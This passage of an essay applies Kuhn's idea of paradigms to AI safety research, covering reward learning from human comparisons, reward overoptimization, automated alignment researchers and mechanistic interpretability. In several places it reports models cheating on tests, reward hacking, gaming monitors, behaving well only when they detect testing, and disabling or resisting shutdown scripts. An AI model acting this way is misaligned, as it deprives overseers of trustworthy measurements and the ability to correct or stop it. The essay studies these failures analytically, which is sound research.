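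In their method, a person compares two video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. People then compare clips of the new behavior, and the cycle continues. If *r*(*a*) is the total reward that the model assigns to clip *a*, the predicted probability that a person prefers *a* to *b* is

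$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

Two clips with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and a clip that is 2 points ahead has an 88% chance. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win. To train the reward model, the researchers minimize the sum over all comparisons of

$$-\,[\,y \log P(a \succ b) + (1-y)\log(1 - P(a \succ b))\,],$$

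where *y* is 1 if the person chose *a*, 0 if they chose *b*, and ½ if they thought the clips equally good. If the model gives *a* an 88% chance and the person chooses *a*, the loss is only 0.13. If the person chooses *b*, it is 2.13, so training changes the model most where it was confidently wrong.

With 700 human comparisons, agents came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, without access to the tasks' real reward functions. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, and in Qbert an agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level.

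When the method fails, it is typically because the agent optimizes only a model of what people want. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent had reached situations that the early comparisons did not cover. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

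Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of failure in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Then they optimized a language model against a small reward model and tracked its gold score. One of their methods was simply to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the small model liked best. For this method, the gold score followed

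$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where *d* measures how far the optimized language model has moved from the original (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 2 and β were 0.5, the gold score would rise to 2 at *d* = 2, then fall back to 0 at *d* = 4. The small model's own score would keep improving the whole time. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

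Part of the reason is random error. If a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus noise, the top-scoring answer is likely to have benefited from lucky noise. When quality and noise vary equally, each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality. But Gao and colleagues showed that this simple noise would only make true quality rise more slowly. Since true quality fell, hard optimization must also have exploited other kinds of error, perhaps on unusual answers like the endless rally in Pong.

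Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results with up to 60,000. The prediction held up well. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the "ground truth" was itself a model, so the result may not carry over directly to human judgment. Researchers have still continued to extend this work. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same comparison formula and looks for a scaling law for the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not identified.

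### Comparing the two matrices

The two lines of work differ on every part of Kuhn's disciplinary matrix.

| | Agent foundations | Machine-learning alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic generalizations | An agent takes the action with the highest expected utility | The comparison formula, the training loss and measured scaling laws |
| Models | An AI system is a rational agent that understands its situation | An AI system is a network whose behavior depends on its training |
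| Values | Proof, generality and removing the incentive to do harm | Measured improvement, accurate prediction and economical use of human time |
| Exemplars | The shutdown problem and its failed solutions | Learning from comparisons and measuring overoptimization |

MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a talk on why the problem is hard, states the theorists' main generalization in a heading: "Coherent decisions imply a utility function". Like the laws that interested Kuhn, it works partly as a definition, in this case of what it means to treat something as an agent. A machine-learning researcher can do without it. In the shutdown problem, the utility function is what the agent pursues, whereas in machine learning, reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and a network that gets a lot of reward may not be trying to get it. Someone who reads both literatures therefore has to keep "utility"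 and "reward" distinct.

The difference in values is easiest to see in how each group repairs a failure. Soares and colleagues considered adding penalties for deception but thought this was the wrong approach, because the agent would still have a reason to search for deceptions the penalties did not cover. They compared it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Christiano and colleagues fixed the Pong agent by giving it more feedback. This worked, but it would not have satisfied someone who wanted to know what the agent would do without supervision.

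Agent foundations fits the table less well than machine-learning alignment does, because Kuhn's exemplars are solved problems and nobody had solved the shutdown problem. Even so, newcomers could learn a method from the problem, which was to write down a utility function, prove what the agent would do, and look for a case where that would be bad. Later authors used the problem as a starting point. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) defends the idea of giving AI systems the goal of shutting down, and so has to answer the worry that such systems would manipulate people into pressing the button, as the agent does when *c* is more than 10. But Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, says in the glossary entry *Pre-paradigmatic* that many of its research problems are about clearing up confusion or finding definitions. The theorists shared a style and some problems, but they had no solution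 that they all wanted to imitate.

### What changed in 2016

Two publications from 2016 made the case for working on existing kinds of AI. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior caused by poor design. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- *side effects*: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route
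- *reward hacking*: it gets its reward for a clean office by switching off its own vision
- *scalable oversight*: it has to tell rubbish from lost property without asking about every object
- *safe exploration*: it shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet
- *distributional shift*: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory

Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments on these problems. They thought it unnecessary to start from extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, which could lead to imprecise speculation. They mentioned the shutdown problem as interesting in its own right, but did not claim that theorists had failed to solve it or that machine learning had succeeded. They also pointed to a large existing machine-learning literature on robustness and safe exploration, so much of what they proposed had precedents outside agent foundations.

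In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, went further and argued that there was a better than 10% chance that developers would build human-level AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. He called such a system "prosaic AGI". Because this could happen, he argued, researchers could study systems trained by reinforcement learning straight away instead of waiting for a theory of intelligence. The work would matter most if powerful AI came early and few people had prepared for it. He also expected lessons from existing methods to be useful for whatever developers built later.

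Christiano admitted that nobody had an approach to alignment that was ready to use, even on paper, and that some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought aligning such a system was probably impossible without understanding intelligence much more deeply. He replied that no argument for impossibility was anywhere near rigorous. He added that if the problem was impossible, it would be very important to know this, because developers would then have to coordinate to avoid a disaster.

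This is an argument about priorities. Christiano did not identify a result that agent foundations had failed to explain. A theorist could have accepted everything he said about how AI might develop and still have thought that theory was the best preparation. He was betting that a certain kind of research would turn out well, as Kuhn thought early adopters of a new paradigm typically do. But his proposal gave members of the older school little reason to think their own methods had broken down.

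### Converts, leavers and newcomers

A paradigm shift would need a traceable community that moved from one way of working to the other. *Corrigibility* shares none of its four authors with *Concrete Problems*, the 2017 paper on comparisons or the 2022 paper on overoptimization. But Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on both *Concrete Problems* and the 2017 paper, and John Schulman worked on both *Concrete Problems* and the 2022 paper. Four papers are a tiny sample, but this is the pattern one would expect if a different group had developed the new exemplars.

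Some researchers collaborated or moved between the groups. Christiano wrote a paper on logic in 2013 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and others. Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI, later led experiments at Anthropic on models trained to behave deceptively. He is a possible convert, though he was already writing about trained networks while at MIRI. A few such careers show that people could move between the groups, but not that most of the older school did.

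In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it had become very pessimistic about alignment research succeeding in time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares then published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for the general public. This loss of confidence looks a little like a Kuhnian crisis, but scientists in a crisis look for another way to solve their puzzles, whereas MIRI's leaders concluded that people should stop building the systems.

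Other theorists, including those at Dovetail, still work on agent foundations, and some recent work on the shutdown problem is written for philosophers and decision theorists. If those readers take up this work, part of agent foundations may become a specialty within philosophy, with its own referees and standards.

Newcomers probably account for much of the shift in balance between the two schools. Most participants in AE Studio's 2024 survey had arrived since 2022, so they could not have abandoned an approach they followed in 2015. Language models gave them something to study. Gao and colleagues used the same setup as InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. By 2022, researchers had applied learned rewards to summarizing texts, answering questions and general assistance. Anyone trained in machine learning could start work on such systems without first learning decision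 theory.

Many newcomers took their concern from the theorists but learned how to do research from another group. They read *Superintelligence* and the forums where MIRI's arguments circulated, worried about the same dangers, and chose different methods. The best case for calling this a paradigm shift is that a community can change its paradigm through its recruits, and the newcomers were the theorists' successors in the sense that they shared their concern. But they had not generally trained under the theorists, got stuck on the shutdown problem and then turned to neural networks for a solution.

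On this evidence, one school grew quickly while another continued on a smaller scale and lost some of its most prominent members to public campaigning. A history that followed individual careers might find more conversions than these papers show. It would also have to show that the converts shared a disciplinary matrix before they converted, which is doubtful because agent foundations lacks a solved problem.

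### Disobedient models as possible anomalies

Between 2024 and 2026, companies and outside testers reported cases of AI models deceiving people, cheating on tests, getting around restrictions or interfering with attempts to shut them down. Some happened in staged experiments and some during ordinary use. For example, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* mentions that the company's model, Claude, had been found taking test answers from a remote server and selecting the results that looked best.

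Neither school seems to regard these cases of models cheating or resisting shutdown as anomalies. Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 that capable agents would by default have reasons to deceive their programmers and resist correction. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that systems would exploit badly designed rewards. Each group can therefore see the cases as confirming what it already believed, while skeptics can say the researchers are reading too much into odd behavior.

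The theory of rational agents fits the behavior of today's models less closely than it seems to. In the shutdown example, the agent disables the button every time, because 9 is more than 7. A model that interferes with shutdown in only one run out of ten is not behaving like that agent. A theorist can answer that today's models only roughly resemble rational agents and will come closer as they improve. A machine-learning researcher can likewise blame almost any bad behavior on poor feedback. Both explanations may be right, but they are so flexible that it is hard to say what result would count against them.

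Some results should be harder to absorb. Agent foundations would face an anomaly if models became far more capable and still reliably accepted correction when resisting would have been to their advantage and they had no reason to think anyone was watching. Machine-learning alignment would face one if a serious failure persisted despite good feedback and careful testing. Models' awareness of being tested may be the closest example so far, because it casts doubt on the measurements the approach relies on. For now, researchers treat it as a problem to solve with better tests, which is how Kuhn expected scientists to treat most anomalies.

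### Automated researchers and agreed scores

An August 2026 study in machine-learning alignment looks like an example of puzzle-solving. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten specified failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth), power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing their results.

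Chen and colleagues measured a method's progress on each benchmark as the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A method that raised a model's score from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap. They then combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. If a method closed 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, its geometric mean would be 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method also failed if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and a monitoring program rejected methods that copied a stronger model or used test data.

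The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic also reports that automated methods closed 85% of the gap on deception while human methods closed 20%, but the human figure averages six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

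The agents mostly stayed close to published work, as one would expect in normal science. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on an existing technique. For power seeking, 95% trained the model on preferences between answers, an approach related to the 2017 work on comparisons. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results. With a clear score and a good literature, the agents made progress for about $4 an hour each, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid people.

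The monitors caught agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the monitors would presumably have more trouble with agents that had learned to hide their intentions.

The main objection is that puzzles with agreed scores leave out the hard part. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks on which people cannot easily tell good work from bad. Agents under pressure to satisfy human reviewers would tend to make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice, and might offer arguments that people cannot evaluate. Agents with the same training might also make the same mistakes, so checking one against another would help less than getting a second human opinion. Individually plausible results could then add up to an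 overconfident claim that a system is safe.

Chen and colleagues largely accept this. They chose failures with public benchmarks partly because that made the work safer to automate, and they say their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also note that nobody can optimize against a failure too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A blog version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

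Defenders of the approach can reply that easier puzzles may help with harder ones. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of experimental work on supervision, on detecting models that scheme and on how training generalizes. Agents have already done similar work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents did better than human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) connects that experiment to the problem of aligning models smarter than people. The experiment still had a score to optimize, but it was at least a small version of the problem that worries the critics.

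The two schools would probably judge this evidence differently. By the standard that Soares and colleagues set in 2015, a lower rate of power seeking on a benchmark shows that a model does fewer of the bad things researchers thought to test, but it is little evidence about whether a more capable model would have a reason to do others. A machine-learning researcher can answer that the improvements carried over to unseen tests, which is the usual evidence that a model has learned something general. Chen and colleagues also checked for a version of the problem that Gao and colleagues had found, in which optimization past some point starts to do harm. They saw no sign of it in Petri, a separate automated audit that simulates conversations of up to five turns, where the models did better as the agents' benchmark scores rose. Because Petri is only a proxy for how models behave in real use, a theorist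 could accept this result and still ask how the models would behave outside the audit.

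## Case history: mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is a narrower specialty than machine-learning alignment. Its researchers work with two kinds of numbers inside a trained network: parameters (or weights), which stay fixed after training, and activations, which the network computes for each input. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

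It is also the part of AI safety with the most explicit claim to a paradigm. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025), Lee Sharkey argues that the specialty inherited a paradigm, has passed through two smaller paradigms of its own, which he calls waves, and has entered a crisis. He admits that the argument is vague and partly subjective. Sharkey knows the material well because he helped introduce the second wave's main method, but he also has a stake in the diagnosis because his team was developing a possible replacement.

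### An inherited paradigm?

Mechanistic interpretability is said to have inherited ideas from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the study of thought through networks of simple units. Sharkey says these include the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can spread across many neurons, that several representations can share the same neurons, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones.

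Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers also use similar methods. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel tested which visual patterns made a particular brain cell fire, and interpretability researchers look for the images or sentences that most strongly activate an artificial neuron. Neuroscientists burn or cool a piece of brain to see what changes, while interpretability researchers set some activations to zero. Similar findings also count as publishable in both fields. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and in 2021 researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network.

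A reader with a background in neuroscience was only partly convinced. The borrowed ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped so much that the ideas didn't clearly belong to any one of them. Switching a part off to see what happens is also about the most basic experiment in any science. The reader agreed that computational neuroscience is the best candidate if one has to choose a parent field other than machine learning, but thought this was an easy standard to meet.

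Sharkey traces where the ideas in mechanistic interpretability came from, whereas Kuhn would first ask who trained the researchers and whom they talk to. Sharkey remarks that surprisingly few neuroscientists have taken up the study of large artificial networks. If the ideas came from neuroscience but most of the people did not, interpretability researchers may have borrowed a set of tools without joining the community that made them.

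### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Sharkey dates the first wave from about 2012 to 2021. At the time, many machine-learning researchers doubted that anyone could find meaningful structure inside a deep network, so finding any was a contribution. Researchers studied networks that classify images and found neurons that responded to recognizable patterns. By 2020 Chris Olah and his colleagues were describing networks in terms of *features*, the properties a network detects, and *circuits*, the weighted connections that build one feature from others. For example, a neuron that detects cars might take its input from neurons that detect wheels and windows.

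But some neurons responded to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. If one neuron can stand for either a cat or a car, tracing the connections between neurons no longer gives a readable account of what the network is doing.

Sharkey treats this as the anomaly that ended the first wave. He also notes that neuroscientists had long known about the same thing in brains, perhaps since 1998, as "mixed selectivity". He calls the oversight a curious deviation from the inherited paradigm, but it is better read as evidence that the field did not inherit the paradigm. People trained in it would have expected such neurons and would not have needed several years to find an explanation that neuroscience already had.

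The explanation that caught on was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and has to keep track of three features. It can give each feature its own direction in a plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

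The activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. The network reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, so the features interfere. The network can replace negative readings with zero, which is a standard operation in neural networks.

| Features present | Raw readings | After replacing negatives with zero |
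|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is present alone comes through perfectly, two present together come through at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature is independently present in 5% of inputs, only about 5% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present in half of inputs, the figure is about 57%. The scheme also makes the neurons polysemantic, since the first neuron (the horizontal coordinate) responds to all three features.

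In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Sharkey regards as the landmark paper of the second wave. The paper comes close to being an exemplar, because a newcomer can work through its small networks and then look for superposition in large ones.

### Sparse autoencoders and their anomalies

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. The second wave's answer was the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation vector using only a few of them. Given activations *x*, it computes strengths *f*<sub>i</sub>, none of them negative, for its dictionary directions *d*<sub>i</sub>, and reconstructs

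$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where *b* is a constant vector. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The squared term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions, the other term penalizes using too much of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the text that activates each dictionary entry and try to say what the entry means. Many entries had clear meanings. Neuroscientists had used similar mathematics since the 1990s.

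The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present. Suppose one feature is present with strength 1 and λ is 0.2. The autoencoder minimizes (1 − *f*)² + 0.2*f*, where *f* is its estimate of the strength, so *f* is 0.9. Researchers called this "shrinkage" and soon developed variants of the method to correct it, as one would expect in normal science.

Other problems were harder to fix. Suppose a network uses one direction for "begins with S" and another, at right angles to it, for "snake". Describing the word "snake" with both directions at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them can give the same result at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. A dictionary with spare entries will therefore tend to learn the combined entry, and its "begins with S" entry won't activate on "snake" even though the network represents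 the first letter. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. In a related problem, *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one broad entry with several narrow ones. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every example, which would amount to memorizing the data. In both cases, the method can find a description that has a lower penalty but represents the network less accurately.

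Sharkey lists these among the anomalies of the second wave, along with more basic ones. Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature. Some features seem to need several dimensions, and nobody knows in general how to tell where one ends. The theory does not explain why features form particular geometric patterns, or what it means for one representation to span several layers.

The dictionaries also leave a good deal out. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate from December 2023, a skeptic objected that existing work failed to explain much of models' performance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites a test in which researchers replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from an autoencoder that had 16 million entries. The altered model did no better than GPT-4 had after 10% of its training.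 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says this kind of error "shows no signs of going away". It adds that the error is not just noise, because larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones missed.

Practical disappointments seem to have hurt the method most. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary ones, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders did similarly poorly at making models forget information. The team did find them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it knows anything about a person or place. But in a report co-written by Kramár, which Sharkey calls "the straw that broke the camel's back", the team announced negative results and gave the method a lower priority.

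Is this a crisis in Kuhn's sense? The two groups list slightly different problems. Sharkey emphasizes the geometry and the lack of a definition of "feature", while Nanda and colleagues emphasize reconstruction error, practical results and self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for one that researchers switch off. The physicists of 1922 agreed more closely on what their theory had to explain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is better evidence of agreement, because people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard, MIT and many other places signed its common list of unsolved problems.

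Like Kuhn, Sharkey also counts a turn to philosophy as a symptom of crisis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) urges researchers to make philosophy a continuing partner, but seven of its nine authors belonged to a philosophy department, so it shows only that the specialty has begun to interest philosophers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* is stronger evidence of crisis, since one author works at the UK AI Security Institute and the other is an independent researcher. The paper proposes defining the whole specialty by the kind of explanation it should produce. Practitioners seldom need to do this while everyone is content with the existing examples.

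### Taking the weights apart

Sharkey suggests parameter decomposition as a way out. Autoencoders break up activations, which are the results of a network's computations. Researchers at Goodfire, the company where Sharkey worked by 2026, compare activations to a model's thoughts and argue that reading thoughts does not explain what produced them. The researchers want to break up the weights instead, which do the computing.

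Any set of weights is the sum of infinitely many possible sets of pieces, so the method needs a way to choose. Suppose a tiny network doubles both of its inputs. Its weight matrix can split in at least two ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

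If only one input is active at a time, the split into two diagonal pieces is better. Given (5, 0), the piece that handles the second input contributes nothing, so deleting it doesn't change the output. The alternative split needs both pieces every time, because their outputs, (5, 5) and (5, −5), have to add up to (10, 0). Parameter decomposition looks for pieces that sum to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed as rarely as possible. Sharkey calls such pieces the network's *mechanisms* and redefines a feature as a property of the input that activates a mechanism.

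In principle, decomposing a network's weights removes several anomalies. The pieces must sum to a fixed set of weights, so their number cannot grow freely, whereas an autoencoder can always add another dictionary entry. One mechanism can also span several layers. In June 2025 the evidence came from very small models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method more stable and recovered known mechanisms, but only in toy models slightly larger than those its predecessor could handle.

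By May 2026 Braun and colleagues had applied a new version of the method to a small but real language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 simple pieces, about 10,000 of which had any effect. On average the model needed only 205 of them at each position in a text. They also used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand, which changed how the model predicted emoticons.

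They tested for feature splitting by giving the method between half and four times as many pieces to work with. The number it used stayed about the same, whereas in transcoders, a relative of the autoencoder, the number of active entries grew with dictionary size. The difference arises because the method has a strict rule that removing unneeded pieces, in any combination, must not change the output. Suppose the method replaced one mechanism with ten narrow copies and used one copy at a time. Switching some of the other nine back on would make the output too large, so the copies would break this rule.

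Some error remains unexplained, however. When the model ran on only the pieces judged necessary for each input, it performed as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. With random amounts of the other pieces left in, the figure was 27%. Braun and colleagues think this compares well with the 10% for one layer of GPT-4, but a percentage of training means something different for a model thousands of times smaller. The decomposition also broke down when the researchers searched hard for damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces. They say complete resistance to such a search may not be desirable.

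The researchers who announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the Alignment Forum called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. One reader doubted this because language models did not seem very sparse, which could mean there was no short list of pieces to find. In a reply about the method's limits, one of the researchers accepted that circuits a model uses nearly all the time are much harder to separate than others, although separating them should be possible in theory.

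### Objections to Sharkey's history

The researcher Adam Shai questioned whether parameter decomposition really departed from earlier work. He took a passage in which Sharkey sets out its new assumptions, replaced "parameter" with "activation", and got an equally plausible case for a method that was already standard. Shai argued that when people call features the basic units of a network, they usually mean features that affect what the network does, so the emphasis on mechanisms was not new.

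Sharkey replied that he had not called the approach a new paradigm or even a new wave. He agreed that it keeps most second-wave ideas, since he designed it to solve second-wave problems, but expected it to reduce the confusion over words such as "feature" and "circuit". Shai's rewriting shows that the definition could apply to either method. But Sharkey's method still requires the pieces to sum to the network's actual weights, which is the technical difference between the two.

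Another reader asked what happens if researchers can explain many of the pieces but are left with a large one that makes no sense. The 2026 version has such a leftover, though training pushes it to be small and unimportant. Removing it alone lowers the model's performance to the level it had reached after 82% of its training, so the leftover matters a little. The sum requirement guarantees that the pieces cover the whole network, but researchers may still not understand all of them.

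Other readers thought the whole dispute was about a word, and one wanted to keep "pre-paradigmatic" for fields that lack a good paradigm. Sharkey had already answered that researchers can be unhappy with a paradigm and still have one. He believes neuroscience has made limited progress with the same ideas and that interpretability therefore inherited a weak paradigm. When Shai asked what difference this makes to anyone's work, Sharkey said it probably makes little. He thought knowing more neuroscience might once have saved the field some time, but that interpretability had since overtaken neuroscience as a source of ideas.

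The sharpest complaint was that the history leaves out older research on explainable AI, which also tries to explain what machine-learning models do. According to this critic, people coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" to separate Olah's work from methods with known weaknesses, and then ran into the same weaknesses. The critic found the failure of sparse autoencoders unsurprising and asked why the community had taken so long to discuss it. This complaint is more relevant to Kuhn's question than the ancestry of particular ideas because it concerns the community's boundary. If interpretability researchers ignore neighboring research on the same problems, they look like a school with its own literature.

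Sharkey concedes part of this. He says interpretability is not pre-paradigmatic as a branch of neuroscience, but could well be as a branch of machine learning, where researchers have had to fight for its recognition and are still establishing an agreed set of facts and methods. He regards both views as legitimate and chooses neuroscience because of his own route into the field. For Kuhn, researchers' training and contact with one another would settle the choice, not personal taste. The people who signed the list of open problems worked mostly at AI companies, safety organizations and computer science departments, which favors classifying interpretability as machine learning.

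### The pragmatic turn

Nanda's team drew a different conclusion from the same disappointments. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by yogesh, quotes Nanda's December 2025 announcement that the team had "pivoted to a new approach". The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its researchers would now choose a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, find a task on current models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

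Nanda's talk on the pivot opened with a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in the company's tests, but this was because the model had become much better at noticing tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations that was associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehavior rose from 0% to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than anything from a sparse autoencoder. Nanda and colleagues doubt that the direction itself carries concepts related to misbehavior, but they acknowledge this as a possible confound.

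In another case, researchers explained a model's behavior without measuring its internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything, it always complied. Others later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction.

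The pivot changed what the team counts as progress. It had spent much of 2024 trying to improve its autoencoders, as measured by reconstruction error, then realized it could not say what a lower error would let anyone do. It now prefers tasks with a clear result. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to discover it. Such a puzzle has a known answer and tests understanding directly, so it could become an exemplar. This one was easier than the real problem, because the colleagues could search training data that contained obviously suspicious documents.

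Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that most of this work is no longer mechanistic interpretability, and they do not mind. They used to do only work that both looked inside models and aimed to explain them, but now include work that meets either criterion. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent people work on pragmatic interpretability. Its list of names includes Sharkey and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the list is a poor guide to who has changed approach.

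*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replied to the announcement four days later. It compares full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can show a programmer at once that several assumptions were wrong, and argues that methods nobody understands may fail without warning on future systems. It also cites progress since 2022, when researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Newer work explains behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models trained from scratch to be easy to interpret. The reply concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding, and takes this as a sign that researchers have a clear target.

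A commenter answered that no one could hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind, and that anything less than full understanding might as well count as pragmatic. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defense of the field, answers such doubts by arguing that people built these networks and can inspect every part, so they should be easier to understand than living things. Complete access may not be enough, though. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple computer chip whose design was fully known, and the methods failed to reveal how it worked.

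yogesh objects that the pragmatic approach mixes two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a chosen measure. Because the measure is easier to see, it will decide which projects survive, and researchers will pay the cost of looking inside models while competing with simpler methods that don't. Another critic thought that people who judge research by its expected payoff within ten years would have turned away Newton and Darwin. The pragmatists say they want some researchers to pursue the ambitious goal, only fewer than now. But they also want to judge that work by its results on practical tasks, which is the standard its supporters dispute.

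### A global workspace in a language model

The most discussed result of 2026 fits neither camp neatly. In July, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues. They looked for the directions in a model's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. If *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activation vector at layer ℓ and *h*<sub>final</sub> the one at the last layer, they compute

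$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right],$$

the average effect that a small change at layer ℓ has on the last layer. The average runs over positions in a text and over a thousand prompts, which separates what the model is generally disposed to say from what it happens to say in one context. Multiplying by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives a ranked list of words for any activation.

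When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared high on this list before the model answered. Replacing the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made the model say "Rugby". The researchers then split the model's representation of each concept into the part made up of these word directions and the remainder. The word part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, even though both changes were the same size.

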